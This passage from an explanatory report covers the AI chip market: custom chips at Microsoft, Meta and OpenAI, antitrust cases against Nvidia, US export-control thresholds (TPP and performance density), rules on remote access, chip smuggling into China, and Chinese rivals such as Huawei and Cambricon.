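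Microsoft and Meta have much smaller custom chip programmes than Google and Amazon. Epoch AI leaves Microsoft's and Meta's chips out of its ownership data because the two companies make so few. Microsoft announced its second AI chip, the Maia 200, in January 2026. The chip has 216 GB of HBM and about 7 TB/s of bandwidth, so its specifications are close to a B200's. Microsoft nevertheless remains one of Nvidia's largest customers. Meta first designed its MTIA chips for the systems that choose posts and advertisements, a steady workload that suits a fixed design. It still relies mostly on other companies' chips for its language models, and has committed to 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, as Peake notes, the same amount as OpenAI.

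Unlike the others, OpenAI owns little hardware and has no cloud business. If it installs all the custom systems in its Broadcom contract, custom chips will have given a company outside the hyperscalers a real alternative to Nvidia. Its plan to buy TPUs as well suggests that it doesn't expect its own chip to cover its needs soon.

### Competition cases against Nvidia

A large market share is legal in the United States, the European Union and China. Regulators can act if a company abuses its position or buys a rival in a way that harms competition, and they have looked into Nvidia for both reasons.

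In December 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission sued to block Nvidia's $40 billion purchase of Arm, a British company that licenses its processor designs to many chip makers. Nvidia gave up the deal two months later. In 2024 news organisations reported that the Justice Department was asking whether Nvidia penalised customers who also bought rivals' chips. Nvidia replied that it wins on merit. The department had not sued by the end of 2025. In the autumn of 2026 Reuters reported that the department was examining the Hugging Face purchase and the Groq deal.

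The Groq deal drew interest largely because of its legal form. US law requires companies to notify regulators before a large acquisition and then wait, usually for 30 days. Buying Groq for $20 billion would have required this. Nvidia instead took a non-exclusive licence and hired Groq's founders and other staff, an arrangement that generally does not require notification. Groq said it would continue as an independent company, and it can still license its technology to others, but it will find it much harder to compete with Nvidia without its founders and much of its team.

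Nvidia's deal with Groq would not have raised the concentration index enough to be presumed harmful. If two companies with market shares of a and b percent merge, the index rises by (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab. Under US guidelines, regulators presume harm in a highly concentrated market when the rise exceeds 100. With Nvidia at 65%, the other company would need a share of at least 0.77%, or about 150,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Groq almost certainly had far less. The guidelines also cover deals that remove a likely future competitor or entrench a dominant company. Those provisions fit Groq better because its chips were a promising alternative for decode, where GPUs are weakest.

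The Justice Department can still challenge the completed Groq deal, but it would be hard to undo now that Nvidia employs Groq's former engineers and sells Groq's chip. The Hugging Face purchase is easier to stop because it has not closed.

In December 2024, the European Commission unconditionally approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software shares GPUs among many jobs. It considered Nvidia likely to be dominant in data-centre GPUs, but concluded that customers would still have other software to choose from. In September 2023, France's competition authority raided a graphics card company that press reports identified as Nvidia, and Reuters reported in July 2024 that the authority was preparing charges. By the end of 2025, neither the Commission nor the French authority had announced formal charges.

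China's antitrust case against Nvidia concerns its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. China's market regulator approved the purchase on several conditions, including that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024 and announced a preliminary finding in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken the antimonopoly law. Fines under that law can reach 10% of a company's annual sales. In November 2025 the White House said China had agreed to end its investigations of US chip companies as part of a trade truce, so the outcome may depend more on trade talks than on competition law. China also has less leverage over Nvidia than it once did, since Nvidia's latest revenue forecast assumes no sales of data-centre computing products there.

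## Export rules and the line between gaming and AI chips

Since October 2022, US companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, introduced the requirement in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), citing China's drive to modernise its armed forces. BIS wanted to restrict AI chips without stopping ordinary sales of graphics cards, so it had to define the difference in numbers.

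The US Bureau of Industry and Security's first definition of restricted chips covered those that were both fast and able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Nvidia responded by slowing the links on its A100 and H100 and selling the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. A year later the Bureau dropped the link-speed threshold because it had concluded that such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones.

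### The two formulas

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old test with two measures:

```
total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length
performance density                = TPP / die area in mm²
```

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add pairs a second. A datasheet counts each pair as two operations, so its figure is twice as high. The A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Multiplying by the bit length cancels the speed gained by using shorter numbers. The RTX 5090 does 838 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and twice as many at 4 bits, and its TPP is 6,704 either way. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts. Exporters have to use speeds for dense calculations, and the die area includes only dies made with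 non-planar transistors.

The rule sorts chips into two groups under the heading 3A090:

| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Under the 2023 rule, the Bureau normally refused licences to send China data-centre chips in the first group. Exporters of those in the second group could notify the Bureau and wait up to 25 days for an objection.

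The Bureau added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Three chips with a TPP of 1,600 have the same combined TPP as one at the 4,800 limit. To stay out of both groups, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 needs more than 500 mm² of silicon, which makes it expensive for its performance. At a TPP of 2,400 it would need more than 1,500 mm², nearly twice the largest die a factory can print. In practice, a single-die data-centre chip must therefore stay below 2,400 to avoid both groups.

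### Where the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 fall

The Bureau treats chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" more leniently. 3A090 does not cover these chips if their TPP is below 4,800, whatever their performance density. Those with a TPP of 4,800 or more fall under 3A090.a, but the 2023 rule let exporters use the notification procedure instead of applying for a licence.

The RTX 5090's TPP of 6,704 is 40% over that limit. The RTX 4090 is only 10% over.

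| Card | TPP | Performance density | Position under the 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, notification possible |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | 7.7 | outside 3A090 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 8.9 | 3A090.a, notification possible |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 6.3 | outside 3A090 |

Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D and RTX 5090 D for China. On the 4090 D it enabled 114 SMs instead of 128, which cut the TPP by 11% and, by Nvidia's account, gaming speed by about 5%. The 5090 D kept all 170 SMs and the full 32 GB of memory, but Nvidia cut its advertised AI speed by 29%. This slowed games very little, because they use the matrix units for only part of each frame.

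Both D cards have a density above 5.92. Either would fall into the stricter group if Nvidia marketed it for data centres, even with no change to the silicon. Nvidia already sells the same die in both markets, as the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000, so the classification depends partly on how the seller describes the product.

In April 2025 the US government also began restricting chips by memory bandwidth, through letters to individual companies. The limit was 1,400 gigabytes a second, according to press reports, and the RTX 5090 D exceeds it at 1,792. That August Nvidia released a second version of the card with 24 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes a second.

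### The rules in force in December 2026

The rules are still based on the 3A090 heading, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended automatic refusal for some data-centre chips under that heading that are bound for China. Since 15 January the Bureau has reviewed applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and less than 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

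Nvidia's H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100, qualifies with a TPP of about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X qualifies with about 20,900, just under the limit. The B200 does not qualify because its TPP is 40,000. The applicant must show that the sale will not reduce US supply, and an independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires a list of remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

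The export rules also cover chips that never enter China. The 2023 rule required licences for exports to Chinese-owned companies abroad, but some exporters thought this requirement had lapsed. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May confirming that it still applied. D:5 is the Bureau's list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

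That left Chinese companies free to rent chips from foreign owners. A rule in force since 19 November covers data centres anywhere in the world that provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in those countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That limit equals about 750 H100s, 300 B200s or 86 Rubins, and 86 Rubins is little more than one 72-GPU rack. Linked data centres count as one, and operators already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule applies to everything in 3A090 except HBM, so nearly 1,800 RTX 5090s would also reach the limit, but RTX 5090 Ds would not count towards it.

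The November rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is US-owned. It formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published in January 2025 to license chip exports worldwide and to control the weights of some AI models. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule.

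### Why separate chips are easier to control

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues argue that governments can regulate AI more easily through its hardware than through data or algorithms. Chips are physical objects that a supplier can withhold, whereas anyone can copy a file. Governments can also count chips and measure their speed. Only a few companies can make the chips, and large groups of them need buildings and power supplies that are hard to hide.

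The separation from gaming hardware strengthens each step of this argument. The chips that matter most for frontier training come from a handful of designers, nearly all of whom use TSMC's factories, and Nvidia sells its newest ones in liquid-cooled racks. If AI developers still trained their best models on GeForce cards, a regulator would have to monitor millions of shop sales and would inconvenience many players. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale and non-AI computing out of such controls. The exemption for gaming cards roughly does this, and it would be much harder to justify if gaming and AI chips were the same.

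Gaming cards can run small and medium-sized models, which somewhat weakens the argument for exempting them from export rules. Chinese workshops have rebuilt RTX 4090s with 48 GB of memory instead of 24, enough to hold larger models. The slow connections between gaming cards make them a poor substitute for data-centre GPUs in training, so the exemption lets buyers obtain some inference capacity but very little frontier training capacity.

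The TPP formula also leaves out memory, which is a bigger gap. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just under the 2023 limits. Its TPP is 2,368 and its 814 mm² die gives a density of 2.9, so it needed neither a licence nor a notification. But it has more memory bandwidth than the H100, at 4 TB/s against 3.35, so it can generate at most 167 tokens a second for one user of a 24 GB model, against 140 for the H100. A rule intended to keep powerful chips out of China allowed one that was better than the H100 at a common kind of inference. The bandwidth limits of 2025 and 2026 partly close that gap, but Nvidia had already sold a large number of H20s.

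### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. It separately estimates that Chinese companies legally owned just over 5% of the world's capacity, or about a million H100-equivalents. On those figures, smuggled chips made up about 40% of the total inside China.

Prosecutors have found only a small part of this trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At $25,000 each, that is about 6,400 chips, or 1% of Epoch AI's estimate. Any estimate of the whole trade must rest mostly on indirect evidence, so the true number could be far from the median. Even a third of the median would equal about 88,000 B200s, enough to fill 1,200 racks. Hardware may be easy to detect in a country whose government is looking for it, but the US government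 cannot inspect data centres in China.

Renting chips has been even harder to police. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, which Nvidia may not sell to China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told the site that some of the training may have taken place in data centres abroad. A new rule will require the operators of such data centres to limit their Chinese customers or apply for licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. The rule does not address chips already smuggled into China.

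### The H20 and H200 in China

Nvidia's legal sales to China have depended on both the US and Chinese governments. In *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, Becher describes how the Trump administration halted exports of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. By then, Nvidia had taken a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for H20 stock it could not sell. After the reversal, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it, and H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter ending in October 2025.

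The H200 followed a similar course. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell it to China in return for 25% of the proceeds. The chips travel through the United States so the government can collect its share as a tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

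By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which was issuing its own import licences one at a time. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. US licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that China would rather create demand for its own chips than keep depending on better ones from Nvidia.

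Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). These sales made up 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. At $25,000 a chip, they would amount to about 96,000 chips. On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to January includes no data-centre computing revenue from China.

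The November rule could cost Nvidia much more than the lost H200 sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that it will cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, or 10 to 14% of the current annual rate, according to Technopolis News. Kress expects the backlog of orders for newer chips to make up for the loss. That is plausible while Nvidia can sell everything it makes, but the loss would start to show in its revenue if supply caught up with demand.

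### Huawei, Cambricon and China's own factories

Chinese chip makers have gained the customers that Nvidia can no longer serve. Huawei's Ascend 910C does about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 12,500. That is more than two and a half times the 4,800 limit and about 80% of an H100's TPP. Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 of the chips and peaks at about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 180 quadrillion for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack. SemiAnalysis estimated that the CloudMatrix uses nearly four times as much electricity as the Nvidia rack, which matters less in China, where power is plentiful.

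Cambricon, a smaller chip designer in Beijing, had revenue of 2.9 billion yuan (about $400 million) in the first half of 2025, roughly 44 times as much as a year earlier. That is still less than a tenth of the $4.6 billion that Nvidia made from H20 sales in the single quarter to April 2025.

Both companies have enough buyers but too little manufacturing capacity. TSMC is not allowed to make advanced AI chips for them, so they depend mainly on SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it prints its finest layers with older equipment, exposing each layer several times. This takes more machine time and creates more chances for defects. Huawei also got around the restrictions for a while by using intermediaries. The think tank CSIS estimated in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies for Huawei this way, enough for about a million 910Cs, which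 use two each.

Memory may limit China's output of AI chips more than processor dies do. The United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024. CXMT, China's main maker of DRAM, is trying to produce its own HBM, and Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next Ascend chips would use HBM it had developed itself. If those efforts fall short, Huawei could have enough processor dies but too little memory to finish its accelerators.

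Jensen Huang argued for years that the controls would hand the Chinese market to these companies, and in April 2026 he called giving it up "a disservice to our country". The sales figures partly support him, because Chinese buyers now have a reason and official encouragement to build software for Ascend and Cambricon chips. But China turned down most of the H200 sales that the United States approved, which weakens his case that looser rules would have kept those buyers as customers.
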